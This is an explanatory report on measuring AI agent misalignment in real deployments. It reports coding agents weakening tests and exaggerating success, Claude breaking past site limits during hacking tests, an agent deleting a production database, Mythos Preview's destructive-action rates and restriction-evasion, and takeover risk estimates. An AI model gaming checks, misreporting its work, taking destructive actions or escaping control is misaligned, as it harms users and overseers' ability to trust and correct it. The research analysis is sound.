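The choice of denominator matters as much as having one. Anthropic first found three of its four break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. Four in the larger collection of 481 million is one in 120 million. That rate is about 2,500 times lower because the larger collection consists mostly of work in which a break-in was never likely.

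*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) directly measured how often coding agents exaggerated their success, or weakened tests and reviews without permission. Zhang and her colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, had a language model read about 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work. They counted a case as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences.

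| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening tests or reviews | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Exaggerating success | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Both collections contain real work, so the gap probably depends on who used the agents, which models they chose and what they asked for. Zhang warns against using these data to compare models, because each model did different work. To show a trend, researchers would need to repeat the measurement on similar work over time.

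Rates from safety tests are not a good substitute, because a test can make models look either worse or better than they are in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied behaved worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. AISI had worried about the opposite error, that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested.

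### Trust and unattended work

People also change how they use agents as they get used to them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, though a typical stretch still lasted less than a minute.

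The longest stretches grew steadily instead of jumping when a new model came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that the growth came partly from users' increasing trust in the agent, and not only from better models. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may exist because people who dislike giving an agent freedom stop using it before their 750th session.

Experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in. A user who is watching can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but can't stop a single command that deletes a database. If the share of unchecked actions doubles, the chance of harm per action must halve to keep the expected harm the same.

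The engineer Lorin Hochstein expects this kind of trust to cause a new sort of accident, though he has no example yet. In Hochstein (2026), *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, he imagines a company that lets agents repair its systems and call a person only when they get stuck. This works for most faults, but eventually the agents meet one they can't handle and make it worse before anyone steps in. The engineers then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Bainbridge described the same problem in automated plants, although the machines there didn't improvise.

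### Greenblatt's three reasons

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, separates three ways in which capability raises risk in Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*:

1. **Worse goals.** More capable models can do more reasoning that developers can't read, and may be likelier to work against their developers without anyone noticing.
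2. **More freedom.** People use capable models more, give them more access and check them less, because that is productive.
3. **More power to do harm.** A capable model is better at sabotage, at escaping control, and at holding on to power once it has escaped.

In the formula for expected harm, the first reason raises the chance that an action is harmful. The second raises the number of unchecked actions and weakens the safeguards. The third raises severity and helps a model get past the remaining safeguards. Because the factors multiply, moderate increases in each could produce a large increase in expected harm.

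Greenblatt estimates that AI that makes AI research three times as fast poses a risk equivalent to a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover, if the company makes no special effort to prevent it. His estimate rises to 5% for AI that makes research ten times as fast, and to 25% for AI that can just about do all of it without people. These numbers are his judgements, and he calls them very uncertain.

Everyday accidents best support his second reason. The Replit agent and Haiku 4.5 did harm because people gave them unchecked access, and Anthropic's study suggests that people check less as they gain experience. These accidents are poor evidence for the first reason, since neither agent needed a hidden goal to cause harm.

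### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may lead clients into more danger because they hire experts for harder climbs.

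This can be true, depending on the numbers. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial digest of the system card, gives results from two tests of destructive behaviour. In the second, testers wrote the beginning of the exchange for the model to continue.

| Test | Earlier model | Mythos Preview | Increase in the other factors that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | 25.0% (Opus 4.5) | 0.8% | 31 times |
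| Continuing from the testers' text | 40–48% (Opus 4.6) | 18–25% | About 2 times |

If the first test is a good guide to real work, Mythos Preview would do more harm than Opus 4.5 only if the number of unchecked actions, the share of errors that get past safeguards and the average severity together grew 31-fold. If the second test is the better guide, doubling the work people give it would be enough. Severity could also rise a lot, because Mythos Preview was much better at breaking into software than earlier models. Anthropic's argument is therefore plausible, but the test results alone can't establish it.

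The digest also reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. That rate is low, but at 0.01%, a hundred million responses would include 10,000 such cases. Anthropic could keep the total down by limiting who used the model, as it did at first.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that more capable AI will become dangerous so easily. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They distinguish what a machine can do from the power people give it. Companies and regulators can limit that power with audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and restricted access, even if the machine isn't perfectly aligned. Companies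 have a reason to do this, since an agent that keeps making expensive mistakes is bad for business.

Several events fit this view. Replit separated its databases within days of the deletion. Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations by the time of its October disclosure, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was delaying its Astra model over fears that hackers would use it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape a test, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found that most of the harms in their collection were small or easy to reverse, partly because agents work mainly with code and data that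 have backups.

But most of these limits came after something had gone wrong, and the companies sometimes took months to find out. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and didn't discover a January 2026 break-in until August. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the companies locked down their systems quickly but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what the models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that several of the worst incidents happened in tests with the safeguards off, and that ordinary businesses are more cautious. Anthropic's figures on automatic approval are evidence against the claim about caution, at least for programmers.

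Limits on agents will probably last if they take little of users' time. Separating a live database from a test copy hardly slows anyone down, so Replit has no reason to undo it. Approving every command takes time all day, and many experienced users have already stopped.
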